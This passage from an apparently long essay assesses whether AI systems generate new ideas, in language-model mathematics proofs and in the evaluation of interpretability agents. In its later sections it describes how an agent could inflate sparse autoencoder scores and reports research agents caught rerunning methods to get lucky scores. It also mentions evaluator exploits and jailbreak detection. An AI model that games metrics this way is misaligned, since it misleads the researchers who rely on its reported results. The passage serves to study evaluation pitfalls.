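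Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that are "already within reach of current mathematics" but that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so much time and effort to discover. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights". In Boden's terms, they describe a system that explores and combines. This description fits their results well, but it applies to the 2025 system, and stronger language models could change what the system can do.

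They also suggest that mathematicians could run a system like AlphaEvolve on large collections of inequalities and label the ones it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard". This would be a new way to sort problems by difficulty, though people came up with it rather than AlphaEvolve. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, cites their public repository of problems.

### Open versions and simpler searches

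Outside researchers can't freely run AlphaEvolve, so several groups have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so those results evidently don't depend on anything unique to DeepMind. With equal budgets, it beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems.

The results may not depend much on evolution either. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two much simpler methods. One has a language model write programs independently of each other and keeps the best. The other has the model write programs one after another, so it can build on earlier ones.

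| Method | Problems on which it matched or beat AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|
| Independent programs | 2 of 9 |
| Programs in sequence | 4 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 3 of 9 |

The sequential method also matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 6 of the 9 problems, and both simple methods compared well with it at every budget. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less exact, because *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* describes the simple method's budget only as probably lower than AlphaEvolve's. Later systems may also have an advantage, because researchers know from AlphaEvolve's records what is achievable, and a newer language model may have seen the published constructions during training.

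Removing evolution was one of the most damaging changes to FunSearch. The problems are different here, but a likely reason for the contrast is that stronger language models write better programs to begin with. Georgiev and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models within AlphaEvolve. On an easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one and still beat the previous record for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, regardless of how the search selected among its programs.

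## Mathematicians' judgments of proofs written by language models

In 2026, language models began to settle well-known open problems from little more than a statement of the problem. Unlike FunSearch, they had no human-written skeleton to fill in, and no numerical score ranked their failed attempts. The search space was mathematical writing in general, so it is harder to argue that people had built the answer into it.

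People still chose the problems, the models learned their vocabulary and techniques from human mathematics, and the proofs had to meet the ordinary standard of correctness. Software can now check proofs written in Lean against this standard, but it accepts any valid argument, whether or not the idea behind it is new. Evidence that an idea is new therefore has to come from mathematicians who read the proofs.

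### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if it is rescaled so that a common distance between its points becomes one unit. Away from the edges, each point has 8 neighbours at distance √5, one step along one axis and two along the other. At distance √65 it has 16, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Each new prime factor under the square root doubles the number of neighbours if the prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

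| Primes in the product | Product m | Neighbours at distance √m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 5, 13 | 65 | 16 |
| 5, 13, 17 | 1,105 | 32 |
| the first five | 1,185,665 | 128 |
| the first ten | about 10¹⁵ | 4,096 |

A grid wide enough to contain these distances needs about m points. Because the primes keep getting larger, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, any n points have fewer than n^(1+ε) unit distances once n is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0.

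The doubling in the grid comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this system 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), so each suitable prime gives a choice between two factors, and k primes give 2ᵏ combinations. The model used larger number systems. The size of a system K is measured by its degree, written [K : ℚ], which is 2 for the Gaussian integers. In a well-chosen system of degree d, a prime splits into d factors and gives d/2 such choices instead of one. A short, fixed list of primes therefore gives more and more combinations as d grows.

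The points now form a grid in d dimensions, flattened onto the plane, so their number grows with d as well. Roughly speaking, if each point has aᵈ neighbours and there are bᵈ points, then

neighbours = points^(log a / log b)

The exponent does not depend on d, so it does not shrink towards zero as it does for the square grid.

Nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, checked the proof and published a shorter and somewhat more general version. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) call letting the degree go to infinity "a novel ingredient". They also found, in the model's chain of thought (the text it wrote while working on the problem), what seems to be an insight similar to one of their own.

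eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. It also quotes a colleague of his on the model's "ingenious ideas". Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, said the result was the first an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

Mathematicians already knew the mathematics that the proof uses. Erdős's problem had a link to the Gaussian integers, and Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that suitable families of larger number systems exist. The model contributed the idea of applying these families to a problem about points in the plane. Mathematicians have begun to build on the result, for example in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The model's idea is new, but it extends a method within a well-developed theory and does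 not change the question Erdős asked.

### A random walk through the divisors

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of its members divides another, as in {4, 6, 9}. In 1935, Erdős proved that for any primitive set, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a cannot exceed a certain fixed number. In 1966, he and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is large, the sum cannot be much more than 1.

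*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proves this conjecture with a method suggested by output from the language model GPT-5.4 Pro. The method combines two standard tools that are more than a century old. One is the Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. The other is the von Mangoldt function, Λ(d), which equals log p if d is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. Adding up Λ(d) over all divisors d of n gives log n.

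This means that the numbers Λ(d)/log n add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. From n, the walk moves to n/d with probability Λ(d)/log n. From 12, for example, it moves as follows:

- to 6 with probability log 2 / log 12 ≈ 27.9%;
- to 4 with probability log 3 / log 12 ≈ 44.2%;
- to 3 with probability log 2 / log 12 ≈ 27.9%.

Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can land in a primitive set at most once. The probabilities of landing on the set's members therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk starts from a suitable random number far above n, it lands on n with probability close to 1/(n log n), which is exactly the term n contributes to Erdős's sum. The sum for a primitive set of large numbers is therefore at most slightly more than 1. (A full proof also has to control the errors in "close to".)

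Tao is one of the eight co-authors, and another is Jared Lichtman, who proved the best-known conjecture in the area in 2022. They describe the method as new and say mathematicians seem to have overlooked it since 1935. The method also gives a short proof of the conjecture Lichtman proved, proves a second conjecture from 1966, and resolves a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which experts had long seen as unifying the whole area.

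Reuse and shorter proofs are two of the criteria for a new frame, and specialists documented both here within weeks. But it was people who recognised the method in the model's output and applied it to the other problems. It is unclear from the abstract how much of the general method GPT-5.4 Pro had formulated, and therefore whether the model or people supplied the description.

### A fluid that breaks down

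The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without bound in a finite time. The official statement has four versions. A and B are the claims that a flow with no external force always stays smooth, and C and D are the claims that a flow can break down even though the force on it is smooth.

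OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem on 8 September. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) gives the exact result: for any positive viscosity, some smooth force, limited to a bounded region and time interval, drives a fluid from rest so that its speed becomes unbounded by time 1 while its energy stays finite. The proof leaves statements A and B open.

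For any flow, one can calculate the force that would make the equations hold. The difficulty is keeping that force smooth as the speed grows without bound. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thread. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren rewrote part of the proof so that other mathematicians could follow it. Their paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), describes the background flow as approximately self-similar, meaning it keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks. This flow does not quite satisfy the equations, but rapidly oscillating pulses cancel the main part of the mismatch, and the rest fades fast enough to leave a smooth force.

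Cancelling a mismatch with oscillations was an established technique. Tristan Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol had used it in a well-known proof about irregular Navier–Stokes flows, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) cites that proof.

Two mathematicians had also recently tried to exploit the force. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assume it makes no difference, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might allow a breakdown. They stacked infinitely many smooth flows into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an infinite cascade, but the combined force was not smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the missing step as a similar construction with a smooth force.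 Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story.

Mathematicians have been much less enthusiastic about the ideas in this proof than about those in the unit distance proof. Lei and Ren call the proof a major advance on the problem. But James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who helped lead the AlphaEvolve survey, said that the manuscript could help the field after serious rewriting, but that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much".

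Checking the proof has also been less straightforward than the announcement suggested. A Lean version accompanied the proof, but in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that the code and the manuscript don't match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of Lemma 8.6, where the manuscript states a stronger estimate than the code proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the computer checked a different proof from the one mathematicians are studying for new ideas.

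On 20 November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result. The evidence that OpenAI's proof contains a new idea remains weak, because the proof's general approach and at least one of its main techniques have precedents in earlier human work. This assessment could change as people finish rewriting the proof.

### Proofs that nobody has digested

Most of the machine proofs from late 2026 are too new or too long for anyone to judge their ideas. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results then had a Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*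 reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

Later that month, OpenAI announced progress on another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. The first half of the problem is to show that the theory is mathematically consistent. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists accepted the Lean proof of this half, although they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. OpenAI had not published the written version when Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* appeared.

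The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem statement, saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle, and believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On this account, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work within a human plan. The second half of the problem remains unsolved, and Witten sees no comparable starting point for it.

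The most famous result is also the hardest to judge. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the primes are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians said that several proof checkers had accepted it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In late November, nobody could yet say whether it contained ideas that would be useful elsewhere.

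This proof offers an unusual chance to test a prediction made before it. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a solution requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Finding either in the proof would be strong evidence of a new frame. If readers instead find a very long combination of known methods, that expectation was wrong. We can't tell which is true from the difficulty of the problem.

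### How reliable the verdicts are

Hindsight can distort expert judgment. After reading the argument about divisors, a mathematician may feel that anyone could have thought of it, since each step is easy to follow. Evidence from before the proof is a useful check on this reaction. Specialists had worked on primitive sets since 1935 without publishing the method, and Tsimerman had failed to disprove the unit distance conjecture. These facts show that the ideas weren't obvious, though not that they were deep.

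Experts can also mistake an idea for a new one when they don't know its source. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Specialists noticed this only after several days with a paper of nearly 250 pages. Early praise for a machine proof therefore deserves less weight than the judgment of people who have traced the proof's sources.

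Without access to the training data, outsiders can't tell an independent rediscovery from a borrowed idea. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for their own work on fluids. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve the models. OpenAI also says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, but Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, described the Navier–Stokes method as similar.

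Outsiders also have only partial information about how much humans helped. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers moved agents to the Navier–Stokes problem after the system's success with the related Euler equations, encouraged different approaches, and used Codex to pass the best insights between groups of agents. None of this amounts to telling the agents how to solve the problem. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it withheld the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes that the advisory group had asked companies to disclose them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can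 replicate it with the model.

A good prompt can contain much of an idea. AlphaEvolve did far better on Nikodym sets after people mentioned what size was possible. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem conveys similar information, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort began with such a rumour.

Laboratories also choose which results to show. In August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. In October, the company reported that it had tried about 4,000 problems in total, from which it published 372 groups of results.

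To measure success without this selection, Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs every model on the same problems with the same budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems that Bloom picked from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of at most $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). This result can't be compared directly with the October release, which used an unreleased model on different problems. Epoch AI reports that people, machines or both had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October.

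Selection matters a lot for claims about how capable the models are, but less for whether a machine has ever had a new mathematical idea, because one good example would be enough. The random walk through the divisors would be just as useful if GPT-5.4 Pro had failed on a thousand other problems, though those failures would suggest that people need to sift through a lot of output to find such an idea.

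Mathematicians also disagree about what counts as a new idea. If a new way to use known objects is enough, both the unit distance proof and the divisor method qualify, and the specialists who know those problems best have said so. Under a stricter definition that requires new objects or a new kind of question, neither qualifies, because number systems of high degree, Markov chains and the von Mangoldt function were already in textbooks. Most good human papers wouldn't meet that definition either, so failing to meet it doesn't by itself show that machines lack an ability that ordinary research mathematicians have.

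### Solving, defining and posing

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three achievements as one: solving a stated problem, introducing a definition that others reuse, and posing a new problem that turns out to be worth working on.

Language models have solved problems that people had already posed. The best-supported example is the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because mathematicians have both checked the argument and understood it.

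The evidence for new definitions is partial. The random walk on divisors is a new, precisely defined construction that has already been useful for several theorems. But it came from a collaboration, and the only documented reuse so far is by the same eight people who introduced it. Clearer evidence would be a term that a model defined itself and that unconnected mathematicians adopted because it made their work easier.

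People supplied the Millennium problems, the Erdős problems and the roughly 4,000 questions behind the October release, and none of these results includes a problem that a machine posed and mathematicians then took up. Some answers do raise new questions. One of OpenAI's October results is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow algorithms for certain tasks must be, and OpenAI says that this reopens questions about how fast computers could do such tasks. If the disproof is right, the model will have changed what researchers ask by removing an assumption rather than by proposing a new problem.

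Tao's recent comments show why this difference matters. On 3 September, he described how a company could use vast computing power to search for a Navier–Stokes solution and keep the process private. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarizes him as saying that this would technically solve the problem but add almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI announced its proof five days later. The company published the proof and an outline of its methods, so the case does not exactly match Tao's scenario, but Maynard and Gómez-Serrano's complaints are close to what he feared.

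A few days later, in a comment that Willison reproduced, Tao compared using good open problems to mining a non-renewable resource. He worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions if a rumour could trigger a huge effort to solve the problem before the original project had developed. He assumes that people produce the fruitful problems and machines use them up. A model that posed good problems would weaken his argument, but showing that a problem is good takes much longer than checking a proof. GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, whereas mathematicians had been learning from Erdős's question about unit distances for 80 years.

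## What the evidence implies for AI agents that do interpretability research

If machines can find new concepts in games and mathematics, AI agents that study neural networks might find better units of analysis than features and circuits. An agent here is a language model that plans a project, writes code, runs experiments and decides what to do next. Whether the inference holds depends on how closely interpretability resembles games and mathematics.

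| Part | Go | Cap sets | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | legal moves | programs that rank vectors | usually directions in activations and the connections between them |
| Search procedure | neural networks and MCTS | a language model and evolution | training a tool that finds directions, or an agent's experiments |
| Evaluator | who wins the game | the size of a valid set | how well a few directions reproduce the activations, and how good their explanations look |
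| Description of the result | people add it afterwards | partly in the program, partly added by people | the result itself |

In Go and the cap set problem, the score doesn't depend on how a result is described. A cap set of 512 vectors is the same size whether a program generates it from a rule or prints it from a list, and AlphaGo could win with move 37 before anyone had explained the move. A search can therefore try many strange candidates, and people can explain the results later.

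Interpretability researchers are looking for a description of how a network works. A network's full list of weights predicts its outputs perfectly, but nobody accepts that list as an explanation. The evaluator therefore has to judge the description itself, and most current evaluators are designed for a form of description chosen in advance.

### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

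x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations in one layer, each d is a direction, and each z is a strength of zero or more. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many directions as the layer has activations, but for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent and hope that it corresponds to a feature. In the basic version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

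(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Researchers then score the result by its reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the quality of the explanations. A language model writes each explanation after reading passages that activate the latent, and the explanation scores well if a model can use it to identify where the latent is active.

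Evaluators that score dictionaries of directions can only compare one set of directions with another. If an agent proposed that the real units were procedures spread over several layers, it would have no dictionary for them to score.

### High scores for random networks

Even for directions, high scores may mean little. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, had a language model explain them, and tested whether that model could use the explanations to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones.

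In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. A control in which every word entered the network as fresh random noise scored close to chance, so not everything passes the test.

One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that text is already sparse, because any given word is absent from most passages. A random network may preserve the differences between words, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to explain. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. The trained models therefore contained more abstract features, although the standard scores barely reflected this.

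*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare. Each type explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones.

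They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions whose directions or activation patterns were kept random or nearly random.

| Score | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting given concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

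The "nearly random" directions could still learn a good deal. In the version that matched full training on explanations, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. A direction that started at right angles to a true feature could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The experiment shows that severely restricting how far the directions can turn barely lowers the scores, which is a weaker result than showing that random directions are as good as learned ones.

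### A task outside interpretability

Researchers can also evaluate features by testing whether they help with a task that people care about for other reasons. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test requests included new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request.

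They expected a classifier built from a few latents to do well on the new data, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns, but a linear probe on the ordinary activations did better. The probe, which is the same kind of formula that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. (This score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.) The best single latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new data.

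The autoencoder had also discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations lost about 0.002 on familiar kinds of data and 0.048 on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap between the latents and the ordinary probe.

The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that lower reconstruction error may be a poor predictor of success on such tasks.

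These results are stronger evidence against the autoencoder than against directions as a unit. The winning probe is itself a single direction, so harmful intent was easy to read from one. But training a probe requires labelled examples, so somebody must already have the concept. An autoencoder doesn't need labels, and Smith and colleagues learned something unexpected from theirs. One latent separated harmless from harmful requests by responding to question marks, since only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

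### Raising a score without explaining more

An agent that optimises these scores could exploit them, as AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its evaluators. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case. Suppose a layer has 2,000 activations and the dictionary has 64,000 latents. The agent uses 2,000 latents to copy the activations, which makes the reconstruction perfect. It makes each of the other 62,000 respond to one particular pair of neighbouring words. If the word-pair latents score 1 for their explanations and the copies score 0, the average is

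62,000 / 64,000 ≈ 0.97

Both scores are excellent, but nobody has learned anything about the network. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active. If a typical word activates one word-pair latent and 1,000 copies, the weighted average is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A limit on the number of active latents would also catch this case, but an agent could look for a milder version that stays within the limit.

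Luck can also raise a score. If an agent tests 150 equally good methods and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best one will look about 5 points better than it is. Testing that method on new data exposes the false improvement.

If an agent proposes a new unit of analysis, researchers need a test that can score both it and the old units. One option is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, especially where a simple shortcut gives a different answer. Another is to test whether it helps someone predict what happens when researchers alter part of the computation. Researchers could also train a network to have a hidden fault, such as a bias that appears only in certain conversations, and see whether the agent finds it.

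| Evaluator | Does it assume the current units? | How a poor explanation can do well |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and sparsity | yes | the dictionary can miss most of the true features |
| Ratings of explanations | usually | latents that respond to single words are easy to explain |
| Agreement with published circuits | yes | the agent may remember the published answer |
| Predictions for new inputs | no | past behaviour may be enough to predict from |
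| Effects of interventions | not necessarily | restricted dictionaries also scored well on targeted edits |
| Finding planted faults | no | ordinary questioning may reveal the fault |

Scoring agents by their agreement with published circuits is a particularly bad way to search for new units, because a better explanation would count as an error. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) had an agent redo six published circuit analyses. It warns against evaluating agents by whether they replicate human explanations, and proposes a measure based on whether parts of the network have similar functions.

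Tests that use planted faults have the clearest right answer, but finding the fault doesn't show that the agent understood the network's internals. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), some interpretability agents rely only on a model's behaviour, and current tools for examining internals have not given agents clear gains. A fair test would compare an agent that can examine the model's internals with an equally capable one that can only ask the model questions. The difference between their success rates would measure how much examining the internals helped.

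### New words for what models represent

Schut and colleagues decided in advance that every concept in their AlphaZero study would be a sparse concept vector. The study therefore can't show that machines find new units, though people often cite it as evidence that machines have concepts that humans lack.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should invent words for what models represent. They cite AlphaGo's move 37 as a case where people still don't understand the concept behind a machine's choice, and the chess experiment from the AlphaZero study, which Kim also worked on, as evidence that people can learn such concepts. Neither example is very strong, because players already had a name for that kind of Go move and the chess experiment had no control group.

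Their argument about confirmation bias does not depend on these examples. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Because of that name, people are more likely to assume that the neuron measures what they mean by sentiment. With a new label, they would be reminded that what it measures may differ from their own concept in ways they haven't discovered.

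Hewitt and colleagues defend new words while accepting that people may be able to describe anything by combining existing ones. They argue that the descriptions could be very long. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words such as "houseboat". On this defence, a new word is mainly an abbreviation, but it can still meet the criterion of shorter statements.

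Researchers have also added new words to a language model. They kept the model fixed and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents the new word, until using the word in a prompt had the intended effect. One of these words stands for the model's own idea of a good answer. This method also restricts the form of a concept in advance, since each one must fit in a single list of numbers. But the new word can be combined with ordinary language, and its effect on behaviour can be measured without a dictionary of directions.

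In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a small Gemma model what its new words meant. They checked each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether it had the same effect. Across seven simple concepts, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour, and the model's longer descriptions produced 83%.

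The model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "single-sentence". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, although a person might also guess that a "lack answer" should be short.

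A description can therefore pass a behavioural test without helping a person understand anything. An evaluator for new units needs a second test, in which people use the description on new cases. The follow-up also started from concepts that people had chosen, such as short or flattering answers, so it is better evidence that models can learn and describe a new word than that they have new concepts.

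### Tuning a method and changing the unit

Interpretability researchers have changed their unit of analysis before. They once hoped that each neuron, a single activation in a layer, would represent one concept, but found that many neurons respond to several unrelated ones. Under the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

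In a small example, a network with two neurons represents five concepts, only one of which is active at a time. The concepts' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

| Active concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Strength along direction C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.81 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 |

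No single cut-off on either neuron picks out concept C, because neuron 1 has the same value for C and D, and neuron 2 has a higher value for B than for C and a lower one for A. A cut-off of 0.5 along direction C does pick it out. An agent that chose better neurons and cut-offs would be tuning a method. Describing the network by directions instead of neurons changes the unit of analysis and raises the new question of how many directions a layer can hold before they interfere with each other.

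*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* is a good example of tuning. Its author gave Anthropic's model Claude an artificial benchmark for sparse autoencoders and left Claude running overnight. By morning, Claude had raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are found. With some human input, Claude then reached 0.97, matching a probe trained with the right answers. Claude had found a 2010 paper on learning dictionaries of directions and turned its algorithm into part of an autoencoder.

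The author hadn't known about the algorithm or expected an autoencoder to reach that score on the benchmark. But people had built the benchmark from known directions, so an autoencoder could at best recover those directions. The improvement may also be specific to the artificial data.

### What research agents have done

Agents that do interpretability research have mostly used existing tools. *Mechanist* (2026) presents a system that forms hypotheses about a topic, tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and checks whether its conclusions hold for other methods, datasets or models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that both searches for features and explains them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that do research on sparse autoencoders. These systems start from units that people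 chose, and there doesn't yet seem to be a documented case of an agent proposing a new one.

Studies of agents doing other kinds of AI research give a better idea of how they use freedom. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on three to five benchmarks and shared the results.

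On all ten problems, the best method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. In an earlier study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents also outperformed people at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, again on a measure of success that people had fixed in advance.

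Many of the proposed methods were similar. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier human work. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to a "refusal direction" that people had found in language models two years earlier.

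Researchers can push agents away from the usual methods. Chen and colleagues ran two agents that could use a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas averaged 36 and 41. In separate behavioural tests, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The ratings show that the agents moved away from the literature, but a training method can be new without introducing a new way to describe what a model does.

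Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. A lucky result would be harder to recognise in interpretability, because nobody knows the right answer for a real network.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do without a fixed score. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review what the agents produced. Each agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus money for computing. The agents searched the literature, fixed technical problems and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

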